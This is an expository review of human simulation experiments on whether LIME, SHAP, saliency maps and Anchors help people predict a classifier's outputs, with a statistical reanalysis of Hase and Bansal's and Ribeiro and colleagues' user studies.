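# Do LIME, SHAP and Saliency Maps Help People Predict a Classifier? The Human Simulation Experiments

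## Feature attributions and the task of predicting a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might label a census record "earns more than 50,000 dollars" or "earns less", or a film review "positive" or "negative". Most modern classifiers learn their behaviour from data, and the resulting neural network or hundreds of decision trees usually have too many parts for anyone to read. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built methods that describe a single prediction after the model has made it. One of the most common descriptions is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. A feature can be a column in a table, a word or a pixel. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) formally describes the attribution as a vector with as many numbers as the model has features.

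*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope behind these scores, which is that showing people what a model attends to "will help them understand how it decides". Human simulation experiments test this hope with questions that have right and wrong answers. Participants study some inputs and the model's outputs, with or without attributions, and then guess what the model will output. If the scores give people knowledge they can use, participants who have seen them should guess more accurately than those who have not. Researchers call a model simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its outputs.

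### How the three methods arrive at their scores

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME treats the classifier as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. To explain why a classifier called a review negative, LIME represents each word as present or absent, makes many copies of the review with random sets of words deleted (5,000 in one example in the paper), and runs the classifier on each copy. Copies closer to the original count for more. Each gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted results and presents the model's word weights as the explanation. Only K words can have nonzero weights, with K small enough for a person to take in.

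For an image, each switch stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and turning it off greys out the patch. The sign of a weight shows whether the feature counts for or against the prediction, and its size shows how much. In one illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

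Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such a list can miss things. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which no set of patches will reveal. If the classifier's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear model. The copies are also random, so a second run can produce somewhat different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting by closeness made LIME fairly robust to this noise, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

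SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the payoff is the change in the model's output. Suppose a model estimates the probability that someone has a high income from two features, age and education. With neither feature known it gives 0.40, with age alone 0.55, with education alone 0.60, and with both 0.80. The two features together raise the output by 0.40, and the question is how much of that rise belongs to each. The answer depends on which one the model learns first, so SHAP works out both orders and takes the average:

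| Order | Added by age | Added by education |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 |
| Education first | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The two averages sum to 0.40, the total rise that SHAP divides between the two features. Age alone adds 0.15 and education alone adds 0.20, for a total of 0.35. The remaining 0.05 appears only when the model has both, and SHAP splits it equally between them. A person who sees 0.175 next to "age" cannot tell how much of it depends on the education column.

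With more features, SHAP considers every subset S of the other features, measures the difference that adding the feature makes, and weights it by |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!, where M is the number of features. That weight is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before the added one. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only the Shapley values meet three conditions together. The scores and the starting value must sum to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice SHAP programs estimate the values. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is a LIME-style regression that weights the altered copies differently.

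The proof does not specify how to handle an unknown feature. Most models cannot accept a record with a blank in it, so "age unknown" has to mean an average of the model's outputs over possible ages. These could be the ages of everyone in the data, or only of people with the same education. Lundberg and Lee define the values using the second kind of average but often compute the first because it is easier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness result holds only for a given choice of average, and that this choice affects the scores.

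Saliency maps are feature attributions for images, and the oldest kind is computed from the network's internals. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the score that a network gives to a class, such as "dog", and computed its derivative with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. They dropped the sign, kept the largest value across the three colour channels, and drew the result as a heatmap. They justified this method by arguing that a linear function approximates the network near a given image, and that the derivatives are the weights of that function. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses.

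Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular successor, instead works on a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid that responds to some pattern in the image. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, averages it over the grid to get one weight per channel, adds up the channels with those weights, and sets negative values to zero. Because negative values are set to zero, the map shows only regions that count in favour of the class. Software then enlarges the blurry map to the size of the picture.

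These methods measure different things, so it is unsurprising that they disagree. LIME removes whole words or patches, a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, and SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) compared the top tenth of words each method selected in a sentiment task. LIME's selection overlapped with that of a plain gradient method by 13%, compared with 10% expected by chance. An experiment with one method is therefore weak evidence about another, even when their displays look alike.

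### Two simulation tasks, and what they leave out

The terms used in the experiments come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, regardless of the true answer. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the model's output and must say how to change the input to get a different output.

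Free-form edits are laborious to collect, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the second task by making the edit themselves and asking participants to predict the new output. For example, a participant might see that an income model put a 38-year-old with a bachelor's degree below 50,000 dollars, see the attribution for that output, and then have to predict the output for the same person with a doctorate. This task is arguably harder to do with a feature attribution, because the score next to "bachelor's degree" describes the record's current value and the display contains no score for the doctorate that replaces it.

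In both tasks participants predict the model's output, which is easy to confuse with the true label. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sorted the measures in 32 user studies by what participants were trying to get right: the true label, the model's prediction, or whether the model was wrong. Suppose the 38-year-old earns 70,000 dollars and the model predicts "below 50,000". In a simulation test the correct answer is "below 50,000", so a participant who reasons well about real incomes is marked wrong.

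Deciding with the model's help is a different task, in which participants typically see the model's prediction from the start and make the final judgement themselves. The result therefore depends heavily on when they follow the model and when they overrule it. An explanation can raise their score by making them defer to a model that is usually right, without teaching them anything about how it works.

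Chen and colleagues give a formal reason for distinguishing simulation, which is predicting the model's output, from predicting the true label and spotting the model's errors. Existing explanations mostly derive from the model, so they can improve a person's understanding of the model without further assumptions. They cannot help the person predict the true label or spot the model's errors unless the person brings knowledge of the task. For example, a highlighted patch on a scan reveals a mistake only to someone who knows where the tumour could be. On this argument, simulation is the most favourable test of a feature attribution. Baer and colleagues accordingly conclude that explanations that fail to support prediction in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

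That seems mostly right, but a simulation score would miss at least one use of attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A reader of that explanation learns to distrust the classifier but may still be poor at predicting its output on the next post. A null result in a simulation test is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that attributions teach people to predict a model than against their use in finding faults.

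### Design choices that decide what a result means

Suppose that in an experiment, people who saw attributions correctly predicted the model's output 80% of the time. Whether that is impressive depends almost entirely on how the experimenters set up the prediction task.

In the original definition of forward simulation, participants see the explanation while they guess, which makes the task trivial for many methods. Hase and Bansal note that LIME's display includes a predicted probability, so a participant can read the answer off the screen. SHAP has the same problem, though less obviously. Anyone who sees the starting value 0.40 and the scores 0.175 and 0.225 can add them to get 0.80 and answer "high income", and could do so even if the features had nonsense names.

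This is leakage, meaning that the explanation reveals the output it explains, so a correct guess does not show that the participant understands the model. Removing the numbers from the display does not prevent it. Pruthi and colleagues describe a degenerate method that highlights the first word of a text when the output is 0 and the second word when it is 1. Participants would soon learn this pattern and predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the classifier processes text.

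Ordinary methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM also reveal the model's answer, though less obviously. They compute their scores for one chosen class, and *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) showed that the top-scoring features can make this class look more likely than it is, because features that count against it get low scores and are left out. For example, if a hospital note reads "pt denies chest pain", the patient's chance of readmission might be 55% based on the full note, but could appear to be 80% without the word "denies". The selection of words therefore pushes a participant who sees only the highlights towards the model's answer.

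One can check for leakage by asking whether someone could guess the output from the explanation alone. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used this check in a score for explanations written as sentences, with a language model as the guesser. They separated the items whose output could be guessed from the explanation alone from those whose output could not, measured how much seeing the explanation along with the input improved the guesses in each group, and averaged the two gains. They estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Since even these explanations leak so often, leakage does not make an explanation bad, but it does make a correct guess by someone who has seen the explanation poor evidence of understanding.

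The more common remedy is to separate the explained items from the test items. Participants study attributions for one set of inputs and then predict the model's output on new inputs without attributions, which is also how Pruthi and colleagues train their artificial "students". Participants then have to remember what they learned, which some of Hase and Bansal's participants found difficult. Another remedy is the edited-input version of counterfactual simulation, which shows the explanation for the original input and asks about the altered one. Baer and colleagues found a third solution for artificial data. Their heatmap marks where the decisive feature lies on a curve but not whether it is a peak or a valley, which determines the class. Experiments that show ordinary highlights during the guess need more careful interpretation.

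A result also needs a control group for comparison. Suppose participants study 16 film reviews with the model's outputs and LIME weights, and then predict 75% of new outputs correctly. If a second group studies the same reviews and outputs without the weights and also reaches 75%, the experiment gives no evidence that the weights helped. The control group must see the outputs because people can learn something about the model from the 16 examples alone.

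Some experiments use each participant as their own control. In the protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees the original input, the model's answer and the altered input, and answers once without the explanation and then again with it. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but with human participants it also introduces a practice effect, because they see each item twice.

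Participants can also predict an accurate model without understanding it. The classifiers in Hase and Bansal's experiment were right on 80.93% of film reviews and 83.49% of income records. A participant who recognised the true sentiment of every review but knew nothing about the model would therefore predict its output correctly about 81% of the time. Experimenters can prevent this by choosing items so that the model is wrong on half of them, which lowers the same participant's accuracy to 50%. In the counterfactual task, they can likewise arrange for half of the edits to change the output, so that always answering "no change" is right only half the time. However, the model errs far more often in a balanced test than it would in ordinary use, so participants' accuracy on the test is a poor measure of how well they would predict the model in practice.

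Finally, participants should have to answer every item. If a method produces a rule that applies to only 10 of 100 inputs, and participants may skip items when unsure, they might answer only those 10, get 9 right, and give the method a score of 90%. If they had to answer all 100 and guessed at random on the other 90, they would get about 54 right. Letting participants skip items therefore favours explanations that are precise but apply to few inputs. Hase and Bansal describe their tests as the first to combine separated items, an unexplained baseline, balanced data and forced answers. Many results from before 2020 lack at least one of these.

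Chance can affect the results of even a well-designed test, so researchers report confidence intervals and p-values. If an experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. A gain of 4 percentage points with an interval from −3 to 11 is therefore compatible with slight harm, no effect or a substantial benefit. Etz, in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?*, quotes the American Statistical Association's definition of a p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a given statistical model is true. Here that model is usually one in which explanations make no difference. A small p-value is evidence against the model, but a large one does not settle whether explanations make a difference.

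## LIME on income records and movie reviews

In 2020 Hase and Bansal tested LIME on two classifiers, one that sorts income records and one that sorts film reviews. Seeing LIME's explanations seemed to make participants much better at predicting the income model, but made little difference for the film model. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) reports the income result as a finding that LIME improves simulatability on tabular data, with a general warning that results in such a young field are not absolute. The warning is deserved, because the published numbers support a much weaker claim.

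### The participants and the two tests

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involve ideas such as conditional probability. The students came in person, earned 15 dollars an hour, and began with a short lesson and a quiz on the explanation method and the procedure. Two scored too low to continue, and Hase and Bansal discarded the data of a third, who had finished implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with a different dataset and a different method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

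Both models were small neural networks, even for 2020. The income model had two hidden layers of 50 units each and was trained on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The review model was a BiLSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and it labelled single sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative.

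Hase and Bansal randomly assigned each participant to one of the two datasets and one of five explanation methods: LIME, Anchors (a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same output), prototypes (a similar known case), decision-boundary explanations (a series of edits that would flip the output) and a composite of the other four. Once each of the ten combinations had at least three complete tests, they assigned all remaining participants to the composite.

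The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again.

Participants could not look at the examples while predicting. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) later made the task depend less on memory by mixing the study items with the test items.

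The counterfactual test had two rounds and no separate study phase. In the first round, participants saw up to 32 inputs, each with its true label, the model's output and an edited copy of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited copy. In the second round, they answered the same questions, each with an explanation of the model's output for the original input.

An algorithm edited each income record by changing one to three columns to random new values, and each review by swapping a few words, usually no more than five, for words that tend to occur in similar contexts. It made 10,000 altered copies of each input. It then picked one at random, either from the copies that the model classified the same way as the original or from those that the model classified differently, depending on which kind the test required. Many of the edited reviews read strangely, and Hase and Bansal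 acknowledge that no real reviewer would choose such words. They kept these reviews because the model must classify odd inputs too, and they wanted to cover all of its behaviour.

Hase and Bansal balanced the forward test by using equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. They balanced the counterfactual test by having half of the edits change the model's output. Researchers still balance correct and incorrect predictions in experiments where language models replace human participants, such as those on film reviews and other texts in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

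### How accuracy changed with LIME

The table gives LIME's results in percentage points. The starting accuracies are averages over the participants in all five methods, because none of them had seen an explanation yet.

| Data in the comparison | Accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records, both tests | 70.74% | +11.25 | +2.4 to +20.1 | .014 |
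| Film reviews, both tests | 62.67% | +0.99 | −8.6 to +10.6 | .834 |
| Forward test, both datasets | 69.71% | +5.70 | −3.4 to +14.8 | .197 |
| Counterfactual test, both datasets | 63.13% | +5.25 | −5.3 to +15.8 | .309 |

Before seeing any explanations, participants correctly predicted the income model's output 71% of the time and the film model's 63% of the time, so explanations had to improve on those figures. Knowing the correct labels would have given only 50% accuracy on these items. Participants had either learned something about the models from the examples without explanations or had decent intuitions about how such models go wrong.

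LIME apparently helped people predict the classifier on income records, raising their accuracy to about 82%. Its estimated effect on movie reviews is close to zero, but the interval is wide enough to include a gain of 10 points or a loss of 8. None of the other four methods changed accuracy significantly on either dataset. The only other significant result was a gain of 9.53 points for prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032).

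Every row of the table pools two sets of results. The first row combines the forward and counterfactual tests, and the third combines income records and film reviews. Hase and Bansal do not publish LIME's result for each test on each dataset, so the pooled figure cannot establish the first finding they list, that LIME improves both forward and counterfactual simulatability on tabular data. If the four combinations of test and dataset contributed about equally to the averages, LIME could have raised accuracy on income records by about 11 points in each test. It could also have raised it by 20 points in the forward test and 2 in the counterfactual test, if accuracy on film reviews fell by 9 points in the forward test and rose by 8 in the counterfactual test. Both patterns roughly reproduce the published averages.

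The distinction matters because, to do better in the forward test, participants had to learn something general about the model from 16 explained examples and apply it to new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they only had to use the explanation in front of them to predict the effect of a small edit. The slides for Hase and Bansal's conference talk describe the gain more carefully, as holding "across forward and counterfactual tests".

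Some methods choose a small set of examples whose LIME explanations together cover as much of the model's behaviour as possible. Hase and Bansal note that LIME might have done better in the forward test if they had used such a method. They did not, partly because no equivalent exists for prototypes or decision-boundary explanations.

### The contrast between tables and text

The p-values, .014 for the income records and .834 for the movie reviews, each come from a test of LIME's gain on that dataset alone. Concluding that LIME works better on tables than on text would require a test of the difference between the two gains.

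LIME's estimated benefit was 11.25 points on income records and 0.99 points on movie reviews, a difference of 10.26 points. If the two estimates are independent, the half-widths of their intervals combine as √(8.83² + 9.58²) = 13.03, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.8 to 23.3 points. LIME may therefore have helped far more on income records than on movie reviews, or slightly less. Independence is a reasonable assumption because the datasets share no items, and participants who returned for a second test switched both dataset and method, so nobody took the LIME test twice.

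The statistician Andrew Gelman described this mistake in a blog post, *the difference* (2005), with an example that closely resembles LIME's results. He imagined two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the experiment were repeated, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The first effect is significant, with a p-value of 1.2%, and the second is no larger than its standard error. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14.1, so chance could easily account for it. In a later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), he made the same point about p-values of .2 and .005, which most researchers would regard as very different.

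The best single guess from this experiment is that LIME helped more with income records than with movie reviews. But Hase and Bansal's data do not establish that difference, nor do they show that LIME works equally well on both, so it would be premature to theorize about why attributions suit tables and fail on text.

### The gain on income records by itself

The tabular result has an interval that excludes zero, so it might seem safe even if the contrast is not. Several things weaken it.

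Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets, which makes ten comparisons. If no explanation had any effect and the ten results were independent, the probability that at least one would reach p = .014 or lower is 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons the threshold is .005, which LIME's p = .014 does not meet. This correction is strict, and a researcher who had cared only about LIME from the start could correct for two comparisons instead, in which case .014 would meet the threshold of .025. But Hase and Bansal compared five methods on equal terms, so ten seems the fairer count, and even that count leaves out the second set of ten comparisons they made by type of test.

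The small number of participants is a bigger worry. Each of the two LIME results probably rests on three or four people. There were 179 responses for LIME on income records and 190 on movie reviews, and a complete test has 32 forward items and 32 counterfactual items, so three people can produce 192 responses. In a group of three, one person who improves by 30 points can produce an average gain of 10 even if the other two don't improve.

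Hase and Bansal calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples, with repeats, from the data already collected. They redrew both the participants and the items, but three participants are few to redraw from. Three draws with repeats can produce only ten different groups, and one time in nine the group is the same person three times.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) shows that simple bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. With five observations from a normal distribution, a typical 95% interval for the mean is about 63% as wide as it should be, and it misses the true value about 15% of the time instead of 5%. The problem is worse with three or four observations. Hase and Bansal's intervals should be less distorted, because part of their uncertainty comes from the choice of items, and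 there were many more items than people. Still, the true uncertainty around LIME's gain is probably larger than ±8.83 points, and the lower end of the interval was only 2.4 points above zero.

Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The interval's half-width was about 9 points, so only an observed gain of at least about that size could be significant. If LIME's true benefit was 4 points, any significant gain in this experiment would have overstated it more than twofold. So even if LIME did help, a better-powered experiment would probably find a gain smaller than 11 points.

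### Improvement without explanations

Each participant served as their own baseline, so repetition could have raised accuracy in the second round even without the explanations. By the second round of the forward test, participants had studied the 16 examples twice and had already thought about every test question once. A person who rereads the examples may notice a pattern they missed the first time. In the counterfactual test, participants were answering familiar questions for the second time. Hase and Bansal therefore go too far when they write that by design any improvement in the second round of the forward test is attributable only to the explanations, and when they say much the same of the counterfactual test. A group that went through both rounds without seeing an explanation would settle the matter, but the experiment had no such group.

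The results for the other methods provide a partial check on practice effects, because those participants also repeated everything. On income records, accuracy rose by only 0.33 points with the composite and 1.68 with prototypes. On film reviews, it rose by 0.99 with LIME and fell by 1.93 with decision-boundary explanations. If repetition alone raised accuracy by 10 points, all of these groups should have improved by about that much, unless the explanations did enough harm to cancel it. Practice therefore seems unlikely to account for LIME's whole gain.

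A small practice effect is harder to rule out. Nine of the ten changes across methods and datasets are positive, and the four other groups on income records gained 3.1 points on average. LIME's gain was about 8.2 points larger than that average, with an interval from roughly −1.9 to 18.3 if we treat the groups as independent. This rough check could mislead in either direction. All participants on a dataset saw the same items, which probably makes the true interval somewhat narrower. Participants may also have learned something from the other explanations, in which case the comparison understates LIME's advantage over no explanation.

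The composite result is hard to reconcile with LIME's 11-point gain on income records. Composite explanations included LIME's weights along with the three other kinds of explanation, yet participants who saw them for the same records gained only a third of a point. The extra material may have distracted them, or the two results may differ by chance, since the 10.9-point gap has an interval of about ±13.6 points. But anyone who accepts the 11-point gain as real needs to explain why it didn't appear when participants received more information.

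Hase and Bansal considered whether regression to the mean could explain the gains. A group that does badly in the first round partly through bad luck will tend to do better in the second, whatever happens in between. They report that the groups with the largest gains had first-round accuracy above the overall average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it, so bad luck at the start is an unlikely cause. They also estimated each group's starting accuracy with a statistical model that pulls it towards the overall average, which avoids overestimating the gain of a group that started low. However, the model also lowers the estimated starting accuracy of a group that started high, which increases its estimated gain. The published tables give only the overall starting accuracies, so it is unclear how much this adjustment affected LIME's result.

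### A claimed confirmation

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) report that an automated version of the test supports the human result on income records. They trained machine-learning models, which they call agents, to predict a classifier's output from an input alone or from an input and its explanation. After training on 16 items, agents predicted 94.2% of outputs correctly with LIME and 82.3% without explanations. After 1,000 items, the figures were 100% and 88.7%.

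These agents saw the explanation of the item whose output they were predicting, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately withheld from people in the forward test. An agent that reaches 100% this way has most likely learned to read the answer off LIME's weights, which is leakage. The human accuracy of 81.9% beside these figures is also not quite comparable, because it pools the results of both of Hase and Bansal's tests, although Chen, Johnson and colleagues present it as a result for forward simulation. The agreement between agents and people is therefore weak evidence that people learn about a model from LIME.

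The same paper includes a more informative human experiment, though it tests a narrower skill. Participants recruited online saw an input with two features and a model's output, and one group also saw LIME's weights. They judged whether the output would rise if one of the features increased. With 20 people in each group, those with LIME were right 69.4% of the time (±12.4 points) and those without explanations 48.6% (±5.6). LIME's weight for a feature estimates how the output changes near the input, so it almost answers the question directly. Many people can evidently read such a weight correctly after some practice. Hase and Bansal's tests were harder because a random edit to an income record or a review may be large and can change several features at once.

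### Working from LIME's weights to an answer

For film reviews, LIME's display showed participants five words with their weights, a baseline, and a total that approximates the model's probability for "positive". A total above 0.5 therefore suggests a positive output, and a total below 0.5 suggests a negative one.

One item in Hase and Bansal's test interface concerns a film that takes "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". LIME starts from a baseline of 0.54 and adds 0.15 for "look" and 0.10 for "best", then subtracts 0.08 for "teenagers", 0.12 for "they" and 0.18 for "cynical". The total is 0.41, so the output is negative. In the edited copy, "crass" replaces "cynical" and "deliberate" replaces "serious". If "crass" counts against the film as heavily as "cynical" did, the total remains 0.41 and the output is still negative. If "crass" is neutral, the total rises to 0.59 and the output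 becomes positive. LIME provides no weight for "crass", so participants had to guess its effect to predict the new output.

Another item from the interface is much easier. The edit replaces "recognizably", which has a weight of 0.08, with "intimately". The original total is only 0.14, mainly because "bothered" subtracts 0.44. Removing "recognizably" lowers the total to 0.06, and "intimately" would have to add more than 0.44 to make the output positive. LIME's weights support a fairly confident answer of "no change".

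Hase and Bansal's own example of success works in the same way. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and its output stayed positive when the sentence was edited to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME's weights for "funny" and "moment", together with the baseline, come to 1.04. "Sucks" subtracts 0.23, which leaves about 0.81 before counting the minor words. The edit keeps both positive words, so "bothers" would have to subtract more than 0.54, over twice as much as "sucks", to flip the output. After seeing explanations, five of six responses from the LIME and prototype groups were correct, up from three of six. Two more correct answers are weak evidence, and a participant could have predicted "no change" just by noticing that the edited sentence still mentions a funny moment.

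In the paper's example of a failure, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After explanations, only seven of 13 responses were correct, and no method had improved on its first-round accuracy. LIME gave a baseline of 0.91 and five words with weights between -0.04 and 0.04. The edit changed three of those words. Even if all three had positive weights, removing them would have lowered the total by less than 0.12 and left it above 0.8, so a participant who understood the display would have wrongly answered "no change".

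The failure comes from how LIME calculates its weights. LIME estimated how the output changes when words are deleted from the sentence, and apparently no single deletion made much difference. The edit added new words, including "devoid", that never appeared in LIME's altered copies of the original. Anchors also failed on this item because its rule required the word "bittersweet", which the edit had removed. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would have to distinguish the features that are sufficient for an output from those that are necessary for it.

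### Whether participants could tell which explanations helped

Whenever participants saw explanations, they rated them from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal told them to judge whether the explanation revealed the model's reasons, even if the model was wrong. They seem to have done so, because their ratings did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect model outputs.

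Hase and Bansal then checked whether higher ratings were associated with correct answers. They used the second round of the counterfactual test, in which participants rated an explanation and predicted the output for an edited copy of the same input. On film reviews (640 responses), a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. On income records (515 responses), the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. There was still no clear relationship after adjusting for some people's tendency to give higher ratings than others.

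As Hase and Bansal note, these intervals do not rule out an association, so the ratings may still be useful. An increase of 5 points per step would mean a difference of about 20 points between ratings of 2 and 6, which would be a useful signal. However, a positive association would have been hard to interpret, because participants may give high ratings to explanations of items they already find easy.

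Participants can rate an explanation method highly and still improve little with it. LIME received the highest average rating on both datasets, 5.36 for income records and 4.78 for film reviews. On the film reviews, the participants who rated it improved by an estimated 0.99 points.

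## SHAP values, LIME weights and rules on tabular data

LIME gives weights for one record without indicating which other records they apply to. Suppose "married" counted towards a high income for a 38-year-old office worker. Someone predicting the same classifier's output for a married student can't tell from the display whether that weight still applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had introduced LIME two years earlier, called this problem unclear coverage in *Anchors* (2018). They proposed explaining predictions with if-then rules instead, whose conditions anyone can check against a new record.

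### LIME against if-then rules

An anchor is a rule that the explained record satisfies. At least 95% of altered copies that also satisfy the rule must get the same output as the original. For a table, the algorithm makes the copies by holding the columns in the rule constant and filling in the rest of the row from real data. It starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and estimates from samples whether the rule meets the 95% threshold. Among the rules that qualify, it selects the one that covers the most copies. On the income data, "no capital gain or loss, never married" was an anchor for a low-income prediction. An anchor for a high-income prediction was living in the United States, being married and working more than 45 hours a week.

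Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in an experiment with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students worked with income records and with records of released prisoners, where a classifier predicted whether each prisoner would be rearrested. They first looked at ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explained prediction, and then a second. At each stage they predicted the classifier's output for ten random new records. Each student used LIME on one dataset and anchors on the other.

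Students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision is the share of correct predictions among the records they did not skip. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of what their accuracy would have been if they had guessed at random on the skipped records. It counts half of those records as correct.

| Data and explanations | Precision | Answered | Seconds per prediction | Estimated accuracy without skipping |
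|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 54% |
| Income, one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 66% |
| Income, one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 72% |
| Income, two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 81% |
| Income, two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 73% |
| Rearrest, none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 | 71% |
| Rearrest, one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 | 77% |
| Rearrest, one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 | 62% |
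| Rearrest, two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 | 64% |
| Rearrest, two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 | 71% |

In two of the four comparisons, anchors clearly helped students avoid confident mistakes. After seeing one LIME explanation of the income model, students made predictions for about 89 of every 100 records and got 28 wrong. After seeing one anchor, they made predictions for only 43 and got none wrong. Anchors are therefore useful when a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction. Students were also faster with anchors, although quick "I don't know" answers may explain some of the difference. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and many said that applying a rule was easier than combining LIME's weights.

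It is much less clear that anchors taught the students more about the classifier. In two of the four comparisons, anchors' precision was higher by 32 and 23 points, but those leads shrink to 5 and 6 points in the last column, which takes skipped records into account. In the other two, LIME's precision was already slightly higher, and it leads by 8 and 15 points in the last column. These estimates are crude, because students could probably have done better than chance on some of the records they skipped. Allowing for that would help anchors more, since students with anchors skipped more records.

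Simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the same thing. They used three tabular datasets and three kinds of classifier, for nine combinations in total. A simulated user who applied each LIME explanation to every new record was right between 66% and 81% of the time, depending on the combination. Anchors were right at least 93% of the time when they applied, but they applied to only 1% to 29% of records. A more cautious simulated user relied on LIME only when its linear model gave a probability above a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues tuned until LIME's precision matched that of anchors. LIME then covered more records in five of the nine combinations, and anchors covered more in four. Real users could not tune the threshold this way, because that requires the answers to the test. Still, the main benefit of an anchor seems to be that it shows people when to stop applying it, and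 its advantage in what they can predict seems small.

### How skipping favours narrow rules

A narrow rule scores well on precision because the records it leaves out do not count against it. *MaNtLE* (2023), which presents a method for explaining classifiers in ordinary sentences, notes that Anchors often gives up coverage to gain precision. Coverage suffers most when a prediction is near the classifier's decision boundary, where almost any change to the record would flip the output. For one man to whom the income model gave a 57% chance of a high salary, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, race, schooling and type of job, and hardly anyone else meets all nine. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases.

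Skipping was more rewarding because the test records were random. The classifier was presumably right about most of them, so students could often predict its output by guessing the truth. By also skipping doubtful cases, they could do well with little knowledge of the classifier. Without explanations, they reached 83.1% precision on the rearrest records. Anchors may have directed them to the same easy cases, since many people would guess that someone who has never married and has no capital gains is on a low income. High precision with that rule therefore does not show how much the rule helped.

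Hase and Bansal also tested Anchors, with balanced items and no skipping. Anchors raised accuracy on income records by 5.01 percentage points (95% interval about −3.6 to 13.6), compared with 11.25 points for LIME. The 6.2-point gap has an interval from about −6 to 19 if the two estimates are independent, so the result does not establish that LIME is better than rules.

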